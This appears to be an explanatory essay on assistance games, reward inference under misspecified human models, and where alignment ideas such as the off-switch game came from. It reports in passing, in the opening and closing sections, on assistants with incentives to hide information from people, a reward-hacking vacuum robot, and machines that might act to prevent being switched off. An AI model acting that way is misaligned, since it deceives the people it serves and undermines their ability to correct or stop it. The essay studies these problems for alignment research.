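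An assistant may also have reasons to interfere with what the person sees, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) identifies three. The assistant can hide something to communicate its private information, though this destroys some useful information. It can also hide something to learn about the person's preferences if the person acts only on immediate reward, but this incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences directly. The third incentive arises when the person makes irrational decisions. The assistant can have these incentives even though both players share the same reward, so a shared reward doesn't guarantee that the assistant will be open with the person.

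### Teaching and interpreting in the kitchen

The first efforts to solve assistance games used small cooking tasks. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) replaced the model of a perfectly rational human with one based on research into how people teach. The pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The pragmatic robot interprets each action as the choice of someone who knows the robot is watching. Each policy depends on the other, so the program searches for a consistent pair, working backwards from the end of the task.

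In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot thinks salad is more likely. The person does nothing for a turn. A robot using standard IRL fails to infer from this that they want soup. Given the same inaction, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup.

With four possible recipes and no initial information, the chance of cooking the right one was:

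| How reliably the person chooses | Standard IRL | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These results were calculated for simulated people. Fisac and colleagues point out that more than one pair of human and robot policies may fit together. If a person presses a blue button to ask for a blue object, the robot can learn that convention, but the reverse convention would work equally well if both expected it. A robot and a person who settle on different conventions will misunderstand each other.

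Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coordinator's long list of rules. A planner that works backwards from the end has already computed how the robot would respond to each human action, so it can find the human's best action for each value of θ and discard every rule that prescribes anything else. The reduction grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

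The new method also works for people who are not perfectly rational, as long as their choices depend on how good each action would be given the robot's later responses. In the solutions to larger problems, the simulated human sometimes waited just to signal which meal it wanted. A human who wanted soup prepared tomatoes, the one ingredient that a sandwich didn't need. A human who wanted a sandwich waited, because starting on any shared ingredient could have confused the robot. On average, the pair cooked the right meal more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught like this. Without teaching, success fell to about 70% for a rational human and 40% for a noisy one. Malik and colleagues also had encouraging evidence from a pilot study that real people teach robots, but they described it as very preliminary.

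### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Even the larger cooking tasks had only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and the assistant doesn't know which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs the person has in mind. Each block placed or removed earns a point if the change is correct and loses a point if it isn't.

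An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses about the house were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version built only about 7% of the house. One of the changes that helped slightly was to reward the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

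AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating possible continuations. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and outputs the assistant's likely best action, the expected future reward, the probable block at each position in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action. The last two outputs let the program simulate the future even though it isn't given the design and can't control the person. With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

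The results also depend on a realistic model of the builder. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well, but small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The researchers then combined imitation with planning, which matched people's actions and speed fairly well. They held this model fixed while training the assistant, so the person again became part of the environment, as in Fern and colleagues' work, and would teach the assistant only as much as the recorded builders had.

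In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant and with an assistant trained to imitate that expert, in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed several others that were wrong for the same reason.

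Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an RLHF assistant for comparison, so the study doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF. They considered RLHF hard to apply because a single action, such as a step to the left, is difficult to judge on its own. The experiment does weaken another of MIRI's objections in the 2022 exchange, that nobody knew how to build uncertainty about human goals into a trained neural network. But the programmers defined each house exactly, as a grid of blocks, and Yudkowsky had already accepted that researchers could train systems to pursue crisp goals in such artificial worlds.

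### Guarantees and one-round solutions

Two papers from July 2026 study when an assistance game has an efficient solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a short game that the players repeat many times. What the person wants can change from round to round. In each round, the assistant sees the person's action, responds, and then sees how much reward the two earned.

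The assistant's policy works like a menu that pairs each thing the person might do with a response, and the person picks the item that suits them best at the time. The more items the menu already has, the less value another one adds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property to find good policies without searching through every pair of policies. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair would have earned, minus a shortfall. The shortfall per round halves each time the number of rounds grows 16-fold, or each time it grows fourfold if the players share a code in advance. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

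The hardness result covers the worst case, so some games may still be easy. The positive result assumes a lot about the person, who must also follow one of the algorithms and change policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac, describes a class of games that are easy to solve exactly. In one example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will add the third, and then the robot will add the fourth. The person wants either a shape that needs both new blocks at the side or a shape that needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.25.

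The person puts a block at the side. Somebody who wanted the first shape would certainly do this, and somebody who wanted the second would do it half the time, since they could start with either block. A robot that interprets the action literally updates its belief to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The second shape still looks more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been sure of the second shape and completed it from the side. The person therefore cannot correct the robot in time. Assuming a more reliable person doesn't help, because the 0.4 already assumes a perfect one. The same failure occurs whenever the robot's initial belief in the true goal is below one third.

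A pragmatic robot escapes by reasoning about a person who anticipates the literal robot. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point. If the literal robot is slightly noisy, with β = 1, the person can expect these totals:

| Shape the person wants | Person builds at the side | Person builds on top |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocks at the side | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| One at the side, one on top | 1.20 | 1.76 |

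Someone who wanted the second shape would now rather build on top, because that removes the robot's doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape, and the pragmatic robot's belief in it rises from 0.25 to 1 if the person reliably picks the better option. The person loses no reward by sending this signal, because the block is in the right place anyway. Lazarski and Fisac proved that when every goal can be signaled this way without losing reward, a single round of this reasoning solves the game. Finding the solution then takes no more computation than it would if the robot knew the goal. The result doesn't apply to the paperclip game, because a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to send the signal.

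They checked the method by calculation on the block example, without human participants. When the robot's initial belief in the true goal is low and the imagined literal robot makes few mistakes, the difference between the person's two options becomes very small. The person then has to be almost perfectly rational for the signal to work.

No company appears to have deployed an assistant trained by solving an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues described RLHF and its variants as the dominant approach in 2025. They left applying assistance games to language models for future work, but sketched how it might be done. The messages in a conversation would be the two players' actions, and a written description of the user's task would replace θ. One language model would play the user, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because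 the judge would know the real task, the assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to deceive the user. An assistant trained this way would learn about people mainly from a language model's imitation of them.

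## When the model of the human is wrong

An assistant trained on a language model's imitation of people would inherit the imitation's mistakes. Simpler methods have a similar weakness, because they all assume a rule for how people choose. Statisticians call the rule misspecified if it doesn't match how people actually choose. A robot may assume the wrong β and so misjudge how reliably people choose. People may also err in consistent patterns that no β describes, or want something that isn't among the robot's candidate rewards.

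### The wrong degree of rationality

If somebody picks the better of two cups 73% of the time, a robot that assumes β = 1 infers that the better cup is worth 1 more than the other, while a robot that assumes β = 0.5 infers a difference of 2. Both robots learn which cup is better, but neither can tell from these choices whether the person is careful with weak preferences or careless with strong ones, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and the reward.

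Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general rule for which errors are tolerable. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. In a given environment, this is true only if one reward can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
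- potential shaping, which pays a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving, with an allowance for discounting;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

A model of behaviour tolerates an error if the person's real behaviour is what the model would predict for an equivalent reward. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the second and third changes don't affect behaviour, because they preserve the differences in value between the actions in each state. Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β. So if the robot needs the full ranking of policies, a wrong β is the only error the model tolerates. If the robot needs only the best policy in the same environment, the model tolerates roughly any error, as long as the person's most likely action in each state is the best one.

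This analysis assumes unlimited data. With only a few observations, a robot that assumes too high a β becomes confident too soon. The scale of the reward also matters if the robot weighs it against something else, such as a penalty for asking a question. In RLHF, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the original model.

People are also more careful in some situations than in others. Suppose the better choice is always worth 1 more than the alternative, but a person makes it 95% of the time near a laptop and 73% of the time elsewhere. A robot that assumes β = 1 everywhere infers a difference of 3 near the laptop and 1 elsewhere. It identifies the better choice in each place, but it will give up too much elsewhere to protect the laptop.

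### Consistent mistakes

Random errors tend to average out over many observations, but consistent ones do not. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, by changing parts of the calculation that dynamic programming uses to value a state. For example, a short-sighted person ignores rewards beyond a few steps, and a person with an illusion of control treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are.

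They first gave the robot the correct model of the person. In small random environments, seven of the eight departures from rationality had a setting at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. Irrational people can be more informative because their behaviour may vary more with what they want. If one cup is better than another by either 1 or 3, a perfectly rational person takes it in both cases. A noisy person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so the robot can infer the difference from how often they choose the worse cup.

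In a driving simulation, the robot had to infer which of four reward functions a driver was following. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, which gave the robot only 0.3% of the information it lacked. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed, which gave the robot 50% of that information.

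These gains depend on modelling the bias correctly. When the robot assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far off to affect their plan. The robot wrongly inferred that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one.

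An approximate model of the bias was often enough. A robot given the kind of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise, and so did a robot with the wrong model of short-sightedness. The people in these experiments were all simulated, each with one known bias. Real people have several biases at once, and researchers can't observe their true reward to check what the robot inferred.

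### How large an error can become

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Their discouraging first theorem applies to any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles. It shows that a person's behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the robot's model while their true reward is far from the one the robot infers, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. A narrow spike in probability at one steering angle hardly affects the overall distribution, but it can completely change which reward makes that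 angle most likely.

Real people are unlikely to have spikes at exactly the angles a robot happens to record. The second theorem rules them out by requiring the probabilities to change smoothly with the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. Under this condition,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/*c*) · average divergence between the person and the model,

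where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

The bound that Hong and colleagues derive for short-sightedness can be too loose to be useful. If there are two actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the robot assumes the person's discount factor is 0.99 when it is actually 0.9, the bound allows a divergence of up to 360.

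Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the robot's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. They saw no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewards with many parts.

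In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude more pessimistically that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They look for exact conditions that keep the error below a given limit, whereas Hong and colleagues exclude the awkward cases by assumption. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses both the ambiguity of the reward and the errors in the model.

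### Whether to assume that people are teaching

A robot may also be wrong about why a person is acting. In the assistance game with four blocks, a robot that took the person's move literally built the wrong shape, and one that treated it as a signal built the right one. Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* which assumption is safer when the robot doesn't know whether the person is teaching.

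They proved a ranking for any game in which both players receive the same payoff:

| Rank | Person | Robot's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Teaching | The person is teaching |
| Second | Teaching | The person is not teaching |
| Third | Not teaching | The person is not teaching |
| Worst | Not teaching | The person is teaching |

The proof that each row does at least as well as the next takes three steps. The first row does at least as well as the second because a robot with the right model of a teaching person does at least as well as one with the wrong model. The second does at least as well as the third because teaching, by definition, helps a literal robot at least as much as ordinary behaviour does. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the robot again does at least as well with the right model. Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is therefore never better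 than the opposite mistake. For example, an ordinary person who walks on the pavement may have picked one of two good routes, but a robot that expects teaching concludes that the grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan then used recordings of 60 people moving through coloured grids, in which each of three colours was either safe or lost them points. The researchers who collected the recordings had told some participants that a learner would see their route and had paid them for the learner's success. The literal robot identified the reward more accurately even when people were trying to teach, though in that case the difference was not significant.

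Differences between people explain part of this. The literal model fitted 30% of the would-be teachers better than the teaching model did. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching dropped to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. So people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

A model that predicts people's actions better doesn't always improve reward inference. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible rewards and nine observations. One model makes the observed actions four times as probable as the other does, but gives the true rewards a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the other model. (The paper misprints the calculation behind 0.148.) The less predictive model underestimates how often one action occurs. Under both models, this action occurs with only one of the rewards, so the mistake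 doesn't affect the inference.

### When the real objective is missing

Suppose a robot arm tracks only three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A person pushes the arm away because they don't want coffee on their clothes, but distance from the person isn't one of its features. The push also moves the cup closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry cups low. This is unintended learning again, but here none of the robot's candidates is right. Keeping a probability for every candidate doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities still add up to one even when all the candidates are wrong.

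Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed that the robot should estimate β from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. If no candidate reward explains a push well, the push looks nearly random, so the estimate of β falls and the robot learns less from it. If a push favours one of two equally likely candidates by 2, then, as in the two-cup calculation, the robot's belief in that candidate rises to 0.88 at β = 1, but only to 0.55 at β = 0.1.

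Estimating β and the reward together is too slow while somebody is pushing the arm, so the robot uses a shortcut:

1. Work out how the push changes each known feature.
2. Find the gentlest push that would have produced the same changes.
3. Estimate β from the wasted effort, as *k* / (2λ · (actual effort − least effort)). Effort is the squared size of the push, *k* is the number of joints, and λ is the weight on effort.
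4. Use this estimate to work out the probability *p* that the person was correcting a known feature.
5. Multiply the usual change in the weights by *p*.

With seven joints and λ = 1, a push with an effort of 10 gives a β of 3.5 if the least possible effort was 9, but only 0.5 if it was 3. Someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed it straight down, so a mostly sideways push probably had another purpose. Step 4 relies on earlier pushes where the researchers knew what each person was trying to correct.

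Twelve people tested the method on a real arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they had to correct, and estimating β brought it significantly closer to the desired behaviour than keeping β fixed (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, the difference was not significant. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher for understanding or completing the task, which is unsurprising because ignoring a push does not teach the robot what the person wanted.

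*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations, where the robot has time to keep a joint belief about β and the weights. The method usually recognised when people were avoiding their own bodies, even though body avoidance was not one of its features. But from a different starting position, some routes that avoided the body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that people were trying to avoid the laptop.

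With this remedy, the robot learns too little when a person cares about a feature it knows but pushes clumsily, because it treats the awkward push as poorly explained. In the example with two candidates, ten such pushes at β = 0.1 move the robot's belief only as far as one push at β = 1. The user study found no significant loss of this kind, but with 12 participants it could easily have missed a small one. The loss did appear in the demonstrations. When people had to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, although the robot's feature favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration often left the robot unsure, and it needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right weights clearly.

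Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. A low β means only that the robot's model doesn't fit the person's behavior. The robot could then stop and ask, which would help in either case.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Dragan co-wrote all of the experimental papers above, so the researchers who relied on the Boltzmann model also did much of the work on its failures. Alignment researchers raised a more fundamental objection. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

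Suppose somebody always carries coffee around a laptop. Several explanations fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly, with some human biases | Keep the laptop dry |
| Takes whatever action scores highest now | 1 for whatever the person actually does, otherwise 0 |
| Behaves this way whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Does the opposite of what the sensible planner would do | Soak the laptop |

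All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observations can't separate them. This problem is harder than the one with the red cup on the left, where moving the cups could help. Without further assumptions, any policy a machine adopts would incur at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Those in the second and third rows need almost nothing more, so they are close to the shortest possible. The sensible explanation must also specify the biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. The explanation in the fourth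 row is about as short as the one in the first, since it only reverses the planner and the reward.

The weakest step is the claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, so their results require a reasonable one. But even if the sensible explanation were very short, simplicity couldn't distinguish it from its reversed version.

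One reply is that people constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a machine will need only a few. Asking people what they want can provide evidence, but only if the machine assumes something about when people mean what they say, because speech is also behaviour.

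### Robots with few features and general systems

The result matters much less for a robot arm with three features. Its designers have already assumed that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which rules out the planners that ignore or reverse the reward. They have also assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the three features, which usually can't express a reward for whatever the person does. The robot can therefore learn useful weights, but only because its designers supplied the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say are necessary. Those assumptions can still be wrong, as they were in the example with the missing feature.

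General systems have nearly the opposite problem. A neural network can represent far more rewards than three weights can, so it is more likely to include something close to the right one, but it can also represent people's mistakes as preferences. For example, if people favour confident answers even when they are false, a large reward model can fit those choices by rewarding confidence. Because the model fits the choices well, β does not drop to signal the error. Bobu and colleagues say that misspecification is harder to detect in a richer set of candidates, and that detecting it takes many varied observations.

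The consequences also differ between a robot arm and a general system. An arm that carries a cup too low will probably repeat the mistake, and its owner can correct it then. Hong and colleagues point out that some new environments magnify small errors in a reward, so no limit on the error guarantees good behaviour everywhere. A general system is more likely to encounter such environments.

The recent findings on stalled robots in *Q-OIL* and on real people building in Minecraft both support studying what people do before choosing a formula to model their behaviour.

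Another approach is to change how people give feedback. In 2025 Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and others tested three ways of bringing people's comparisons closer to the model that an RLHF algorithm assumes. They showed people the quantities in the model, trained them to follow it, or reworded the question. All three had significant effects. Chan and colleagues had similarly suggested that people might learn to give robots short-sighted demonstrations, because these can reveal more.

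### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong thing to infer, because they don't capture the full content of human values. Better models of people would not answer this objection. A choice between two answers records which one somebody picked, but not whether they picked it out of fairness, habit or politeness. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale, in which case no reward function represents them properly, however good the inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility, and they doubt that combining everyone's preferences is the right way to serve many people.

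"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good doctor, for example, does not simply do whatever a patient would choose. The paper's criticism of preference-based alignment comes partly from inside the field, since its co-author Tan Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote the work on language-guided assistants that infer a person's goal in a puzzle game.

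The objection is strongest for systems that serve many people. If one person wants a cup carried lower, their preference is a reasonable target, and a standard for robot arms would probably require respecting it. An assistant with millions of users has to handle conflicts between them, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reward learning doesn't settle whose reward to learn. But agreed standards would still need interpretation in new cases. A machine that learned how to apply them from people's judgments would need a model of how those judgments relate to the standards, and that model could be wrong too.

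## Would alignment have had these ideas without concern about catastrophe?

Roboticists developed many of these methods so that people could push a robot arm less often, or guess sooner which cup it was reaching for. Alignment researchers might therefore have reached the same ideas even if nobody had worried about catastrophic risk. For that to be true, the mathematics must have existed already, somebody must have had another reason to ask about misspecified goals and shutdown, and the answers must have come at roughly the same time.

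| Idea | Early statement | Stated purpose | Nearest equivalent from elsewhere | How it reached alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible motion | Dragan and colleagues, 2013 | Seamless collaboration | Programs that choose sentences a listener will understand, 2010 | Citation, and Dragan herself |
| Helping before the goal is known | Fern and colleagues, 2007 | Help for office workers and people with dementia | Scheduling software from Microsoft, 1999 | Citation |
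| Learning from pushes | Bajcsy and colleagues, 2017 | Robots that people need to correct less | Coactive learning for web search, 2012 | Grew up alongside alignment work, with Dragan in both |
| Learning from comparisons of behaviour | Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Programming robot swarms | Bradley and Terry's statistics, 1952 | Citation by Christiano and colleagues |
| Assistance games | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Aligning a machine's values with people's | Hidden-goal MDPs, 2007 | Began there |
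| The off-switch game | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Keeping the ability to switch off capable machines | None that is close | Began there |
| Inverse reward design | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017 | Coping with misspecified rewards | Optimal reward design, 2010 | Began there |

### What the researchers said they wanted

The roboticists mostly wanted machines that were pleasant to work with. The legibility papers refer to seamless collaboration. Javdani and colleagues complain that steering a robot directly is tedious and makes some goals impossible to achieve. Losey and colleagues describe "seamless physical interaction" as an open problem, and want robots to be as responsive and fluid as the people beside them.

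Little of this was safety research even in the ordinary sense. Losey and colleagues rely on impedance control, which other engineers had studied for decades, to keep people safe, and add learning so that people have to push the robot less. The legibility planner sometimes brought an arm closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect. This work therefore shows that research on convenience can produce methods useful for alignment, but it provides much less evidence about whether ordinary safety engineering would have produced them.

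The first paper on assistance games gives both long-term and short-term reasons for its work. It opens with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, that if people can't interfere effectively with a machine, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then write that solving this problem has "long-term implications for the future of AI and its relationship to humanity", and cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the same sentence they mention "short-term utility for the design of usable AI systems", and in the next they list self-driving cars, personal assistants and human-robot interaction. In the conclusion they present the game as a framework for designing human-robot interaction algorithms, and then return to Wiener.

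It is hard to say which reason came first for a paper with four authors. Stuart Russell had publicly voiced concern by then, in a 2014 article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek that warned against complacency about superintelligent machines. But in 1998 he had already proposed inferring rewards from behaviour.

*Inverse Reward Design* takes the terms "negative side effects" and "reward hacking" from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published in 2016. The citation ties the work to people who worried about advanced AI, but it is weaker evidence that concern about catastrophe motivated the work. *Concrete Problems* deliberately discussed accidents with ordinary machine learning, used a cleaning robot as its running example, and argued that nobody needed extreme scenarios to take such accidents seriously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues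 do call lava a "rare but catastrophic terrain", but they are referring to the loss of one robot. They end by saying that they are excited about the short term and about the general study of value alignment.

Concern about catastrophe is clearest as a motive in "The Off-Switch Game". The paper quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

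### Who paid

The funders divide less neatly than the motives.

| Work | US government funders named | Funders concerned with AI risk | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA | | |
| Javdani and colleagues, 2015 | NSF, DARPA, Office of Naval Research | | Okawa Foundation |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | NSF, DARPA | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Future of Life Institute | Berkeley Deep Drive |
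| Bajcsy and colleagues, 2017 | NSF, Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Open Philanthropy Project | |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017 | NSF, Air Force Office of Scientific Research | CHAI, Open Philanthropy Project, Future of Life Institute | |

A US military research agency helped fund every paper in the table. Funding from people worried about catastrophe appears only from 2016, and it supported a paper about pushing a robot arm as well as the papers about value alignment.

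Funding acknowledgements are weak evidence of why researchers did the work. One of the DARPA programmes that supported assistance games was called Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, which has no obvious connection with robots or AI risk. Another funder, Berkeley Deep Drive, is a centre for research on automated driving. The NSF support in several of these papers was a graduate fellowship, which funds a student rather than a particular project. Likewise, a grant from the Future of Life Institute doesn't prove that a paper would not have been written without the institute's concerns. These grants may have let the Berkeley group do more of this research, and sooner, but the papers don't record who paid for which part.

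### Much of the mathematics already existed

The hidden-goal MDP is the strongest candidate for an earlier version of assistance games. Fern and colleagues proposed it nine years before those games, without mentioning superintelligence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a special case of their game, in which the unknown reward parameter specifies a goal. They say the crucial difference is that the person in the older model has no incentive to teach.

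That difference now looks smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both papers with introducing assistance games under different names, and count Dragan and Srinivasa's work from 2013 and Javdani's from 2015 among the earlier small-scale assistance games. Laidlaw's co-authors include Russell and Dragan, who helped propose the 2016 version and now share the credit for it. The teaching human was an important theoretical addition, but Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building experiment returned to the older arrangement and didn't train a teaching human.

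Researchers interested in video games had also worked on similar ideas. Javdani and colleagues cite two systems, from 2011 and 2012, in which a computer-controlled companion infers what the human player is trying to do and helps. Both treat the player as a noisy optimiser and plan with a POMDP. Kris Hauser's 2013 system for steering robots already helped with a distribution of possible tasks.

The idea of weighing uncertainty about a user's goal before acting is older still. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, a program that read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then chose whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar, based on the expected utility of each.

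Suppose that a wanted action is worth 1, an unwanted one costs 2, a question costs 0.2 and doing nothing is worth 0. With probability *p* that the user wants the meeting, the three options are worth:

| Option | Expected value | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | *p* is below 0.2 |
| Ask, then act if the user agrees | *p* − 0.2 | *p* is between 0.2 and 0.9 |
| Act without asking | 3*p* − 2 | *p* is above 0.9 |

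The robot in the off-switch game, published 17 years later, has nearly the same three options. In both cases the machine consults the person because it is unsure what they want, and stops when it is sure enough. Horvitz was worried about programs being irritating, and he also included the downside of interrupting somebody, which the off-switch game leaves out.

Economics also contributed ideas about misaligned objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the problem is not peculiar to machines, and cite Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Economists call it the principal-agent problem, in which an employer, for example, has to design incentives for an employee. The match with AI is only partial, because an employee has their own desires and a robot has none until somebody specifies them. In the assistance game, the whole difficulty therefore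 comes from what the robot doesn't know, and better incentives would not help. The economic theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s, is closer to the assistance game because team members share a payoff but know different things.

Even the theorem that made assistance games easier to solve relies on control engineering. It uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except the person's goal, an idea from a 2013 paper on decentralised control by Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis.

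Little of the mathematics depended on concern about catastrophe. Inverse reward design is a partial exception. Its parts already existed, but Satinder Singh and his co-authors had asked which reward a designer should write, and nobody seems to have asked before 2017 how to infer what a designer wanted from the reward they wrote.

### Would anyone have asked?

Misspecified goals were an easy problem to find, though researchers can have the right mathematics and never apply it to a particular problem. NASA researchers studying human operators in 1965 noticed that designers adjusted a performance index until the result looked good. Ten years later, Kerr collected cases of misspecified goals in organisations. The 2010 edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook describes a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so it dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. Anyone who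 trains agents professionally eventually encounters such behaviour and has a commercial reason to stop it.

But an engineer whose robot drove into lava would ordinarily add a penalty for lava and release an update. Alignment researchers proposed a less natural remedy, a robot that doubts its own reward function from the start. That design makes most sense to somebody who can't risk learning from the first mistake. Concern about catastrophe is one reason to think that way, but there are others. A company that makes self-driving cars can't treat the first fatal crash as a routine bug report. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a similar precedent, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. They cite an investigation of it when they warn that wrong assumptions about users expose faults in software.

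Shutdown is the harder case. Horvitz recommended that users be able to start and stop an automated service directly. Industrial robots have emergency stops that cut the power. In both cases the designer guarantees that a person can stop the machine, and never needs to ask whether the machine would have a reason to prevent it. That question becomes pressing only for a machine that can foresee being stopped and act to prevent it.

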